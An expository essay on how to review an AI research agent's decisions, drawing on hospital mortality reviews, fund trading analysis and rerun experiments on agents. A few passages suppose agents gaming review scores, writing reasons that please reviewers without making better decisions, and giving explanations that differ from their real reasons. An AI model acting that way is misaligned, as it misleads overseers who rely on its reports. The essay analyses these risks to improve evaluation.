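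In the study's ratings of overall quality after discussion, 17% of the variation came from differences between records that other pairs also noticed. Another 41% (0.58 − 0.17) came from views that only the two partners shared, up from 21% before they talked. The remaining 42% was individual. Averaging the partners' ratings halves only the individual part, so the reliability of the average is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.41 + 0.21), or 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.21 for the ratings before discussion, so talking barely improved reliability.

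An organiser who looked only at agreement within the pair would put 0.58 into the Spearman–Brown formula and get a reliability of 0.73 for the average of two, more than three times the real figure. The average of two physicians who had never worked together would have a reliability of about 0.25 without any discussion, slightly better than the partners'. The partners agreed more than strangers even before they discussed a record, which suggests that they had learned each other's habits on earlier ones.

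Klein and colleagues' Dutch committee fits this pattern, since its verdicts on preventability changed when a different member presented the case. A consensus score should therefore count as one opinion, however many people took part. To find out how reliable consensus scores are, the organiser needs a second group to judge some of the same cases without hearing from the first. The organiser should lock reviewers' independent scores before the meeting and keep them as the official ones. A reviewer who learns in the meeting that they missed a log entry can record a corrected score beside the original and cite the entry.

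### Why a meeting can help when reviewers disagree

The reviews can be useful even when reviewers agree poorly on scores. When a patient dies at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an automatic e-mail asks the staff who cared for the patient to review the death. The hospital's *Brigham Mortality Review Tool* explains that staff report complications, delays and communication problems, say whether they think the death was preventable, and suggest improvements. They can also praise colleagues and ask for confidential support.

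Mendu, Lu and colleagues look back on seven years of the programme in *Reflections on implementing a hospital-wide provider-based electronic inpatient mortality review system*. Of 7,856 deaths, 91% had at least one review. Staff rated 5.2% of the deaths as possibly or likely preventable, but they agreed only slightly on preventability (kappa 0.185). Even so, the hospital used the reviews to find problems with communication, end-of-life care and transfers between hospitals, and to improve care.

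Scores are only comparable if reviewers use them the same way, but a report of a problem only has to be true, and someone else can check it. If three nurses each name a different fault in the same patient's care, the hospital has three possible faults to investigate, even though the nurses didn't agree on any of them.

Suppose a faulty tool shows the agent the wrong remaining budget in 40 of 200 runs, and each reviewer notices this in a quarter of the affected runs. Two reviewers who read all 200 runs will each report the fault about ten times, but they will both report it in only two or three runs. Their kappa is about 0.21, close to the hospital's. Still, the chance that one reviewer misses the fault in all 40 runs is about 1 in 100,000, and an engineer needs only one report to confirm and fix it.

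This works for recurring faults that someone can verify, but much less well for judgments that nobody can check, such as whether the agent lacked imagination. In the Boston programme, the share of deaths that staff rated as possibly preventable stayed level for seven years. The fixes may have prevented few deaths, or the noisy ratings may have hidden an improvement. To find out whether a fix worked, a hospital has to measure the problem itself, for example by counting transfers that went wrong.

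### Learning and scoring

A meeting can find faults only if people are candid, which is risky when the same meeting is used to judge them. In *Once you get one maternal death, it's like the whole world is dropping on you*, obstetric staff in Ghana described meetings about mothers' deaths that turned into a "blame game". A trainee said many colleagues tried to avoid the meetings, though nearly all participants found them helpful for learning from mistakes. Several midwives said they were left out of the audits and never heard the conclusions, so the audits missed any facts they could have contributed.

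Being judged can also change how doctors treat the next patient. In *Systematic review of psychological, emotional and behavioural impacts of surgical incidents*, a British surgeon says that an incident might make him "much less prone to taking any form of risk", which is not always best for the patient.

Publishing results creates a stronger incentive of the same kind. Since 1994 New York State has collected and periodically published death rates for each cardiologist who performs angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. The rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were. *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005) describes an anonymous survey of these cardiologists. Of those who replied, 79% agreed that publication had sometimes influenced whether they treated a patient, and 83% agreed that patients who might benefit may go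 without the procedure. The adjustment was not good enough to avoid punishing doctors who take riskier cases, according to 85%. The survey recorded what doctors believe, so it can't show how many patients went untreated.

A hypothetical patient shows why a doctor might refuse to perform an angioplasty. She has a 40% chance of dying without the procedure and a 20% chance with it, but the state's risk adjustment misses part of her illness and puts her risk with treatment at 10%. Treating her would halve her risk of dying but probably worsen the doctor's published mortality figure, which wouldn't include her if the doctor declined.

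Even a programme set up for learning can end up being used to compare hospitals. Lalani, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy*, interviewed 40 managers and clinicians at five English hospital organisations about the national programme of death reviews. Some thought its main purpose was regulation or managing performance. At the organisations that run general hospitals, interviewees said boards used death figures mainly as a benchmark and worried that publication would invite unfavourable comparisons. Lessons often stayed within one department, and staff seldom checked whether a fix had worked.

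Training a research agent on review scores could have much the same effect as publishing a surgeon's results, even though the agent has no reputation to protect. The agent would learn to make choices that reviewers rarely fault, probably by asking conventional questions and making modest claims. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already narrowed their claims when AI reviewers attacked the basis of the work, and rewarding high scores might strengthen that habit. Scores for individual decisions leave out the bold hypotheses that an agent never proposed, just as New York's figures leave out the patients whom doctors turned away.

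Training could also make later logs less useful for both learning and scoring. An agent rewarded for well-received decisions may learn to write reasons that reviewers like without making better decisions.

If scores will appear in a public ranking, engineers presenting their own agent's run have a reason to defend the agent instead of pointing out a bug in their setup. A laboratory can separate scoring from learning by drawing cases for scoring at random, having reviewers judge them alone, and choosing different cases that look instructive for the meeting. It can then keep anything said in the meeting out of the ranking and the training rewards. If lessons from the meeting go into the agent's instructions, the laboratory should test them on new research questions, since the agent might do better on the old case only because it now has the answer.

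### A conference for AI failures

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt the hospital conference to mistakes involving AI tools in medicine. Their process has five steps:

1. Someone detects an error or near miss.
2. Staff fill in a standard intake form, which includes the input, the AI's output and what a safe output would have been.
3. Investigators preserve the evidence, such as logs and the version of the model.
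4. A group from several professions reviews the case.
5. The group assigns a corrective action and tracks it.

Each action has a named owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan. Mui and colleagues call the process "blame-free but not accountability-free" and want whoever runs it to be independent of the AI's developers and vendors. If a log is missing, reviewers still go ahead with the case and treat the gap as a fault to fix.

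The group classifies each case on four linked questions. In one of Mui and colleagues' examples, a doctor asks an AI model about refilling methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week. The patient's bottle is labeled for daily use, and the model recommends refilling it with the same instructions. The last column of the table applies the same questions to the research agent that dropped its main claim after a small test.

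| | Question | Methotrexate case | Dropped claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete records and a wrong label on the bottle | A null result from a small early test |
| Mechanism | How did the risk arise? | The model deferred to the label and missed a well-known hazard | The agent treated weak evidence as decisive |
| Clinical pathway | What did it do to the work? | A recommendation that could poison the patient | A paper built on a weaker idea |
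| Corrective action | What will change? | An automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review | An automatic calculation of what effect the test could detect, before the agent may drop a claim |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism keeps a group from fixing only the case in front of it. Checking the dose frequency protects everyone who takes the drug, while correcting the label would protect one patient. The corrective action also changes the system instead of telling doctors to be careful. The equivalent instruction for a research agent would be a line in the prompt asking it to think harder before dropping claims.

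Mui and colleagues tested the classification on five cases. Two clinicians classified each case on the four questions and agreed on all 20 labels. This is weak evidence of how the scheme would work in practice. The cases were illustrative, each with a clear mistake, and the intake form already included what the model had got wrong and what it should have said. The raters' initials, SB and PM, match those of two of the paper's authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. The labels are also phrases and sentences rather than choices from a fixed list, so someone had to decide when two of them meant the same thing.

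Even if the 20 matches out of 20 are taken at face value, a true agreement rate of only 86% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools. On research logs, the mechanism will probably cause the most trouble, since Kirgis and colleagues could not agree on why their agents had failed.

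### An agenda for one run

A research group could review one run in an hour, divided into thirds as in the Ottawa model. The engineer who set up the run should present it, because they know about bugs and restarts that the log may not explain. The agent can't present it, because the reasons it gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to its choices.

| Time | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
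| Before the meeting | Reviewers lock their scores. The facilitator picks two decisions on which they split and one that the agent handled well. | Facilitator |
| 0–20 minutes | A reminder that no score will change in the room unless someone cites an entry in the log. Then the research question, the budget and the state of the run at each decision, without the result. | Engineer |
| 20–40 minutes | The lowest and highest scorers explain their reasons, and others look up disputed facts in the log. The facilitator then reveals what happened next. | Facilitator |
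| 40–60 minutes | The group looks for causes in the model, its instructions, its tools and the budget, and chooses at most three changes. | Facilitator and engineer |
| After the meeting | Each change gets an owner, a date and a measure of whether it worked. | Owner of the change |

Reviewers explain their scores before seeing the result, to reduce hindsight bias. Junior researchers should speak first, since they may hesitate to contradict senior ones.

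In the invented example, one reviewer gave the agent a 2 for calling method B "the clear winner", and another gave it a 4. Discussion doesn't settle what the paper needed, so the reviewers keep both scores.

The engineer then notices that the testing script prints each score without a margin of error, and that nothing prompts the agent when it skips a planned step. The group decides to add the margin of error to the output and to have the software require a written reason for each skipped step. The engineer agrees to make both changes within two weeks. In the next ten runs on new questions, someone will count how often the agent drops a method whose score is within the margin of error of the best one.

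## Measuring a decision against its alternatives in trading

Investment firms rely less on expert opinion than hospitals do when they judge past decisions, because trading decisions are easier to measure. A fund manager makes many trades a year, each recorded with a time and a price, and later market prices show what a different choice would have earned.

### Paper trades and real trades

The simplest alternative to a trade is the same trade carried out perfectly. In *The Implementation Shortfall*, Perold (1988) defines the shortfall as the gain from the perfect trade minus the actual gain. In the perfect trade, the manager buys every share at once, without fees, at the market price when the decision is made. In reality, buying takes time, tends to push the price up, incurs fees, and may stop before the order is complete.

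Suppose a manager decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is 50.00. The trader buys 8,000 of them at an average of 50.20 and pays 400 in fees, and the price ends at 51.00. The paper gain is 10,000 × 1.00, or 10,000. The actual gain is 8,000 × 0.80 − 400, or 6,000, so the shortfall is 4,000.

| Source of the shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price than at the decision | 8,000 × 0.20 | 1,600 |
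| Shares the trader didn't get | 2,000 × 1.00 | 2,000 |
| Fees | | 400 |
| Total | | 4,000 |

The split separates the manager's idea, which was worth 10,000, from the execution, which lost 40% of it.

Luck still affects the result. If the price had ended at 49.00, the paper trade would have lost 10,000. The real trade would also have lost 10,000 (8,000 × 1.20 + 400), so the shortfall would have been zero. The trader did the same thing in both cases, but missing 2,000 shares increased the shortfall when the price rose and reduced it when the price fell. One trade's shortfall is therefore weak evidence about the trader. An average over thousands of trades shows whether the firm tends to miss the shares that go on to rise.

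The right comparison also depends on what is being measured. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry*, a working paper from Boston College, argues that implementation shortfall suits the cost of an investment strategy, while the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, suits the quality of execution. VWAP is the average price of all trades in a share over a period, with large trades counting for more. If the day's VWAP was 50.30, the trader who paid 50.20 did better than the market that day, even though the price had already risen since the manager decided to buy.

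Reviewers can similarly use research logs to separate a choice from its execution. Suppose an agent decides to test a claim on 500 examples, but a bug makes its script read only 250. An engineer can fix the bug and rerun the test, which takes one more experiment. The difference between the two results comes from the execution, and a reviewer can judge the choice of a 500-example test separately.

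### Comparing trades with random ones

Implementation shortfall takes the manager's idea as given. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea itself by comparing managers' trades with random ones. The data came from Inalytics, Di Mascio's employer, which analyses managers' decisions for investors such as pension funds. The dataset covers 783 portfolios from 2000 to 2016, worth $573 million on average, with 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. Most managers picked shares by studying companies, and held about 78 at a time. They kept little cash and could not borrow, so they usually had to sell one share to buy another.

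For each purchase, the alternative was to put the same money into a random share that the manager already held. For each sale, it was to sell a random other holding. Nobody had to draw lots, because the average return of all the shares in the portfolio is what a random pick would earn on average. The value of each trade is then

value of a purchase = return of the share bought − average return of the holdings

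value of a sale = average return of the holdings − return of the share sold

Suppose a manager sells a share that gains 10% over the next year, while the average holding gains 9%. The sale scores −1 point, because selling a holding at random would have been one point better on average. A comparison with the whole market would be less fair, because the manager could sell only the shares in the portfolio.

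Akepanidtaworn and colleagues adjusted the returns for common sources of risk, such as company size, and found opposite results for buying and selling.

| Time after the trade | Purchases, compared with random | Sales, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | +0.34 points | +0.03 points |
| 90 days | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| 180 days | +0.83 | −0.50 |
| 365 days | +1.16 | −0.80 |

An audit that stopped after a month would have found nothing wrong with the sales, but after a year the managers were doing worse than if they had sold shares at random. Every check showed a gain on purchases and a loss on sales, although the sizes varied. Leaving out the smallest companies cut the yearly gain on purchases to 0.46 points, while the loss on sales ranged from 0.49 to 1.04 points across methods.

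The managers seemed to have the skill to sell well. On days when a company announced its earnings, their sales did more than 1.5 percentage points a year better than on other days, and beat random selling. Their purchases were about equally good on both kinds of day. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues favour the explanation that managers gave selling too little attention. Managers put their effort into finding shares to buy, and one described selling as "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". They were more than 50% more likely to sell their best and worst performers than shares with middling returns, which suggests that they looked at whatever stood out. An earnings announcement made them think about a share they might otherwise have ignored, but it also brought new information, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of attention from that of better evidence.

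The study evaluates a type of decision instead of a person. The funds beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year on average, so a review of the managers would have passed most of them and missed their poor selling. A review of single sales would probably have missed it too, since each sale may have had a sensible reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of sales with the alternatives. The managers may not have noticed it because the usual performance reports show poor purchases more clearly than poor sales.

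Dropping a hypothesis in research is a little like selling a share. An agent could be good at proposing hypotheses but poor at deciding when to drop them, and a grade for its final paper would combine both skills.

### How long luck takes to average out

Investors often pay advisers for luck, partly because skill takes a long time to show. The information ratio is a manager's average yearly return above the benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return from year to year. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5, which is good.

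To check that such a record isn't luck, an analyst divides the average excess return by its standard error. This gives the t-statistic, and by convention a value of about 2 is enough to rule out luck. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so

t = information ratio × √years

With a ratio of 0.5, t averages 2 after 16 years, so half of the managers with this much skill would still fall short of 2. The analyst would need about 31 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the skill. After five years, roughly one in eight of these managers would still be behind the benchmark. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would have a t-statistic above 2.

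The funds in the selling study beat their benchmarks by 2.6% a year with a standard deviation of about 5.7%, a ratio of 0.46. At that ratio, a fund would need 19 years of returns for its t-statistic to reach 2, but the study had only five and a half years of data on the average fund.

A manager's record contains more decisions than years, but the result of a single decision is noisier. Suppose a share's return typically differs from the rest of the portfolio's by 30 percentage points in a year. To detect a loss of 0.8 points per sale with a t-statistic of 2, an analyst needs (2 × 30 / 0.8)², or about 5,600 independent sales. The average manager in the study sold shares in about eight companies a month, so one manager would need around 60 years to make that many sales. The study detected the loss by pooling hundreds of managers, and its estimate for sales is four standard errors below zero.

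The same arithmetic applies to agents. A laboratory can't tell from the results in five logs whether an agent is good at dropping hypotheses, but with several hundred logs it may be able to tell whether dropping a hypothesis after one test is a bad habit.

### When people review financial decisions

People still review many decisions in finance. Brokers and fund managers commonly have best-execution committees, which meet every few months to check whether orders got good prices. Since the committee starts from measured costs, its members mostly explain the unusual cases. They might ask whether a large shortfall came from a slow trader or from a share that few people were selling.

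Some managers also write a trade rationale before they buy, giving the reason for the trade, how long it should take to work, and what would make them sell. A later reader can then see whether the manager was right for the stated reason. Suppose a manager buys shares in an airline, expecting fuel to get cheaper. Fuel gets more expensive, but a rival offers to buy the airline and the shares jump. The trade makes money even though the rationale was wrong. A forecast that a log reviewer writes down before seeing the result serves the same purpose.

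Most loans have no daily market price, so banks use a method closer to chart review. Reviewers who didn't make the loans read a sample of the files and check whether the risk grade fits the evidence. Outcomes take a long time to arrive, and they are weak evidence about a single file because many weak borrowers repay and some strong ones fail.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test of how much such judgments vary at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic descriptions of customers, and underwriters, who set premiums, priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Most executives expected a figure of around 10%. The median was 55%, which is the difference between quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 for the same customer. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a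 claim will cost, the median was 43%.

The company hadn't noticed because normally only one underwriter prices each customer. A laboratory that gives each log to a single reviewer is in the same position. The underwriters' mistakes don't cancel out, because a premium that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the claims.

A noise audit like this doesn't need a correct answer, so a laboratory can run one on research decisions that nobody knows how to grade. But it can't detect a bias that all the reviewers share. To detect that, the laboratory needs something like the trader's comparison of a decision with its alternatives.

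### Restarting an agent from a decision

A hypothesis that an agent dropped has no market price, but an engineer can return the agent to an earlier point in its run. The engineer saves the agent's files, the text it had in view, and its remaining time and money, then starts copies from that point, telling some to keep the hypothesis and others to drop it. Each copy runs to the end, and graders score the results without knowing which instruction each copy received.

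This only works if the saved state is complete. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an environment "forkable" if the same actions have the same range of results from a restored state as from the original. They worked with agents that fix software bugs, where the environment is a set of files and tests, and kept only tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns. A research agent's environment is harder to restore because the agent searches the live web and rents computers. A copy restarted a month later might find a newly published paper that answers its question.

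The engineer must also decide how long the choice binds the agent. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), the software restricts the agent to one kind of action for a single turn and then lets it choose freely. A research agent that has to keep its hypothesis for only one turn might drop it on the next, and both groups of copies would then do the same thing.

The number of reruns depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose that an agent's paper succeeds 30% of the time with one option and 50% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reruns per option is

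n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each run had $3,000 to spend on the language model. At that price, 90 reruns would cost $270,000 per option, or $540,000 to judge one decision between two options. The first two agents spent less than half their money, so the total might be half that. These estimates leave out the graphics processors and the experts who would have to grade 180 papers.

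### What reruns can't average out

Even 180 reruns may not settle whether the decision was good, because the hypothesis is either true in all of them or false in all of them. Suppose the agent drops its claim after a weak test, when the claim still has a 46% chance of being true. If the agent keeps the claim, its paper succeeds 50% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false. Switching to a safer idea succeeds 25% of the time.

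| | Keep the claim | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns if the claim is true | 50% | 25% |
| Reruns if the claim is false | 10% | 25% |
| What the agent could expect at the time | 28% | 25% |

Given what the agent knew, keeping the claim was slightly better (0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 10% = 28%). But if the claim is false, switching will do much better in the reruns. Reruns average out the luck in how the agent carries out its plan, but not the luck of whether the claim was true, so a grader who relies on them would make the same mistake as someone who judges a bet by its result.

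To average over that luck as well, a laboratory needs many decisions of the same type, involving different claims, as in the selling study. It would therefore learn more from rerunning each of 90 decisions twice, once per option, than from rerunning one decision 180 times.

Rerun results also depend on how well the agent does the later work, whereas a share's price after a sale doesn't depend on the seller's skill. If the agent tests a good hypothesis badly, the hypothesis may look worthless in the reruns. The reruns would then show that this agent lost nothing by dropping it, but an expert could still be right that a competent researcher should have kept it.

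### Experiments that replay agents' decisions

Several groups published work on replaying or comparing agents' decisions in 2026, mostly to train or improve agents. Chen and colleagues, for example, replayed an image-search agent to compare settling for an answer with taking another look. *Agents' Last Doubt* covers 1,036 decision points from agents built on two small language models. From each point, the researchers tried every kind of action the agent was allowed to take, for 3,115 results in total. They scored each result by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for cost and serious errors. They tried each action only once per point, and they acknowledge that one result isn't the same as an action's expected value.

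Li and colleagues also used one try per decision. For up to four decisions per run, they restored the state from just before the decision, had the agent take a different action, and let it finish. The original decision scored 1 if the original run solved the task and the alternative didn't, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise.

The score for any one decision is very noisy. Suppose the agent's choice leads to success 50% of the time and the alternative 30%. A single comparison will favour the better choice 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7), favour the worse one 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3), and tie the other half of the time. This noise matters less in training, because the errors average out over 24,000 runs, but a reviewer judging one particular decision can't rely on that averaging. Training with these scores raised the share of test problems the agent solved to 41.7%, from 36.4% with ordinary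 training, although the replays increased the total computing from 188 to 321 processor-hours. Ordinary training given the same amount of time reached 36.7%.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, avoided reruns by using existing runs. When two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded, they labelled its direction as the better one. They also used single runs in which an agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. They turned 502 such forks, 112 of them from research tasks, into questions for language models, which saw the log only up to the fork. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better direction with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%.

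In the example with success rates of 50% and 30%, only pairs with opposite results would produce a question. The better direction would win 35 of every 50 such pairs, so 30% of the labels would be wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to remove mislabeled questions by keeping only questions where several AI judges agreed with the label after reading the whole record. But the judges knew the result, so outcome bias may have affected them. It may also have affected the two human reviewers who checked 100 questions. Of their clear preferences, 98.8% matched the labels, but they also knew how each direction had turned out.

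The models did worst on forks where the evidence for the better direction came only from substantial later work. They averaged 21% on these forks, which is worse than guessing. Pan and colleagues conclude that such decisions require predicting later work, which current models do badly. For some of these forks, it may also have been impossible for anyone to know the better direction at the time.

An agent's score depends partly on luck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on the same programming task from the same start, and the copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. To improve results, they then tried copying an agent partway through a run, clearing its chat history but keeping its files, and continuing from whichever of four copies scored highest.

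In one run on a puzzle about fitting shapes together, three of the four copies kept refining the old approach. The fourth switched to a very different one and scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. All four copies had the same files and instructions, so they differed only by chance. If each copy had been testing a different option, a reviewer would have credited the winner's option with the whole difference. Keeping only the best copy from a set of reruns also measures the luckiest result more than the typical one.

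To check an agent's stated reason for a choice, an engineer can change the evidence behind the choice instead of the choice itself. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes removing one of the ten documents a search agent saw at a chosen step, then replaying the run from that step. Everything before it is identical, so any lasting difference shows the document's effect. According to the paper's subtitle, a document's usefulness when judged on its own does not predict this effect.

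### A random benchmark for research choices

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes close to the trading study's method. Six models each read up to seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working either alone or as a team of copies. They also ranked the experiments and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged which experiment in each set of five was most valuable.

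The agents' first choice matched the auditors' in 38% of cases, while a random pick would match in 20%. However, the agents' choices did only 3 points better than always picking the experiment the agent wrote down first, with a plausible range from 8 points worse to 15 points better. Beating a random pick is therefore weak evidence of skill, because a simple habit such as taking the first idea can do it too. It would be sensible to include both comparisons in any test of agents' choices.

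The labels came from models that already knew the results, and each model made its proposals only once per paper and setup. Whether a test passed also depended on the threshold the agents chose. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis, and all the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the tests passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth, with a threshold of 8, failed. Anyone who counts successes in reruns should set the threshold beforehand and use the same one for every option.

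### Which decisions are cheap enough

Each of Kanke's experiments had to run on one graphics processor within 45 minutes. Other decisions take far more compute to test, and the table gives rough estimates for four of them.

| Decision | How to test the alternatives | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which of five small experiments to do first | Run all five | $15 to $24, including the agent's proposals |
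| Whether to drop a method after one training run | Train each of three methods 20 times | $2,400 at $40 a run |
| Which approach to pursue on a task that a program can score | 16 full runs for each of two options | $1,900 to $8,000 |
| Whether to drop a paper's main claim | 90 full runs for each of two options | Up to $540,000, plus grading |

The third row uses the costs that Cai and colleagues report, about $60 to $250 a run for most of their tasks. With 16 runs per option, a laboratory can detect a gap as large as the standard deviation between runs, which was 13 points on the programming task. Detecting a 5-point gap on that task would take about 110 runs per option.

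The second row doesn't require rerunning the agent. In the invented example, the agent trained one model with each of three methods and kept the method with the highest score. With 20 training runs per method on file, an analyst can draw one score per method at random, see which scores highest, and repeat this thousands of times. Doing the same with the average of three scores per method shows how much the agent's planned repeats would have helped.

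Extra runs can help less than a strict reviewer expects. Suppose one method is 1 point better than another, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. The better method scores higher 64% of the time with one run each, and 73% of the time with three runs each. The four extra runs cost $160, so whether they are worth it depends on how much the paper relies on picking the better method.

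For the most expensive decisions, a laboratory can build the comparison into runs it already plans to do. Suppose it plans 200 runs. When an agent wants to drop a hypothesis after one small test, the software randomly assigns that run to one of two equally likely groups. In one group the agent may go ahead, and in the other it must first run a larger test. With about 100 runs in each group, the laboratory could detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 50%, and it would pay extra only for the larger tests and the grading. The larger tests would also show how many of the hypotheses that agents wanted to drop were worth keeping.

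## Comparing agents by their review scores

A laboratory with reviewed logs from several agents will want to know which agent makes the best decisions. In 2015 the British government planned a similar comparison of English hospitals. Clinicians would review 2,000 deaths a year, and the government would rank the hospitals by how many of those deaths were avoidable. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that the ranking would be invalid and unreliable. They objected to how the plan counted avoidable deaths and to how few deaths it would cover at each hospital.

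### Counting deaths above a cut-off

Under the plan, a death would count as avoidable if the reviewer thought there was more than a 50% chance that better care would have prevented it. Suppose better care had a 60% chance of preventing each of 100 deaths. It would have saved about 60 patients, but the method would count all 100 deaths as avoidable. If the chance were 20% for each death, better care would have saved about 20 patients, and the method would count none. The overcounting and undercounting cancel only if the chances average 50% among deaths that had any chance of prevention. Abel and Lyratzopoulos expect that far more deaths had a small chance than a large one, so the count would miss the preventable deaths that the small chances add up to.

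One proposal is to keep each reviewer's percentage estimate of how preventable a death was, and multiply the average by the number of deaths. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues advise against adding up such percentages, because single estimates are so noisy. The noise doesn't average out, because a death that nobody could have prevented belongs at 0%, and any error in its rating pushes it up. If most deaths belong near zero, the average comes out too high.

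Scores for decision quality have less of this problem if most of them fall in the middle of the scale. A laboratory should therefore compare agents by their average scores rather than by how many decisions fall below some grade, since that count doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a disaster.

### Too few deaths per hospital

England had about 160 acute hospitals, so 2,000 reviews would cover 12 or 13 deaths at each. In earlier studies, reviewers had judged about 5% of deaths preventable. At that rate they would find about 100 preventable deaths among the 2,000, less than one per hospital. Even if all the hospitals were equally safe, about half would have no preventable death in their sample, and about 20 would have two or more by chance, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking.

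Abel and Lyratzopoulos then considered a case more favorable to the plan, in which software could pick out deaths of which half were avoidable. They call this highly unrealistic. With 13 such deaths from each of 160 equally good hospitals, the number of avoidable deaths per hospital would vary like the number of heads in 13 coin tosses. In a typical year, the hospital that looked worst would have 5.5 times as many avoidable deaths as the one that looked best, and seven or eight hospitals would have ten or more.

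### The review of 3,400 deaths

The government's plan seems to have grown out of research by Helen Hogan and colleagues. Their largest review, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), covered 100 random deaths from each of 34 English hospital trusts. The 67 doctors reviewed records only from trusts they had no connection with. A second doctor read 486 of the records, and agreement between the two doctors on whether a death was avoidable had a kappa of 0.45, even though the reviewers had training, a set form and expert advice.

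The reviewers judged 123 deaths avoidable, or 3.6%. The share was 5.2% in the ten trusts studied in 2009 and 3.0% in the 24 studied in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues give other possible reasons for the fall. The later patients had more serious illnesses on record, and reviewers had become more aware of orders not to resuscitate. The wording of the question had also changed slightly, and doctors may have grown more reluctant to criticise each other. Similarly, if a laboratory reviewed one agent in spring and another in autumn, and revised its form between the two reviews, it couldn't tell whether better scores came from a better agent or more lenient reviewers.

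Hogan and colleagues also compared the reviews with each trust's standardised mortality ratio, which is its deaths as a percentage of the number expected for its mix of patients. If reviews and ratios both measured the quality of care, trusts with high ratios should have had more avoidable deaths. The share of deaths judged avoidable was only 0.3 percentage points higher in a trust with a ratio of 115 than in one with 105, with a plausible range from 0.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The reviewers could have looked up a trust's ratio or known its reputation, which would have made the link look stronger than it was.

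Avoidable deaths are a small share of all deaths and differ little between hospital trusts, so a trust's mortality ratio mostly reflects other deaths. The grade of an agent's finished paper may be an equally poor measure of how well the agent makes any one kind of decision.

### Why reviewers overcount rare faults

Even 3.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of deaths that were avoidable. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* puts it below 1% after adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers. If 1% of deaths were avoidable, reviewers who recognised two thirds of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the others would flag 3.6% of all deaths, and most of their flags would be wrong.

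Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer studied this effect in 2001 using reviews of 111 American deaths. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later used the same reviews to compare two rating scales. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* and The Conversation's *Deadly medical errors are less common than headlines suggest* report that the share of deaths judged preventable fell as the question became stricter.

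| Question | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Could optimal care have prevented the death? | 22.7% |
| Was the death probably or definitely preventable? | 6% |
| Would the patient have left hospital alive? | 6% |
| Would the patient have had three more months in good cognitive health? (adjusted for variation between reviewers) | 0.5% |

The last step changes both the question and the statistics, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The adjustment matters because, according to KFF Health News, in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others disagreed. If one reviewer in nine puts the chance that a death was preventable at 80% and the other eight put it at 5%, the average is 13%. A study that asked only the first reviewer would have counted the death as avoidable.

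The 0.5% figure is itself uncertain. APSF (2001), a critique in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, notes that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review and only 29 had more than two. Those 29 must have had about nine reviews each, so most of what the study learned about disagreement came from them. The critique adds that the final figure rests on about seven patients, 6% of the 111. The sample wasn't typical either, since it included extra patients who had developed abnormal laboratory results in hospital. These objections weaken the exact figure more than the general point, which follows from the arithmetic of rare events.

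The same arithmetic shrinks the differences between agents' review scores. Reviewers like Forster's average physician flag 64% of real faults and 17% of sound cases. They would flag 19.4% of decisions by an agent that makes a bad choice at 5% of its decision points, and 21.7% of decisions by one that does so at 10%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are bad | 5% | 10% |
| Bad decisions that a reviewer flags | 3.2% | 6.4% |
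| Sound decisions that a reviewer flags | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| All flags | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Agent B makes twice as many bad decisions but gets only about an eighth more flags. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 4,600 decisions per agent, compared with about 430 if the reviewers made no mistakes.

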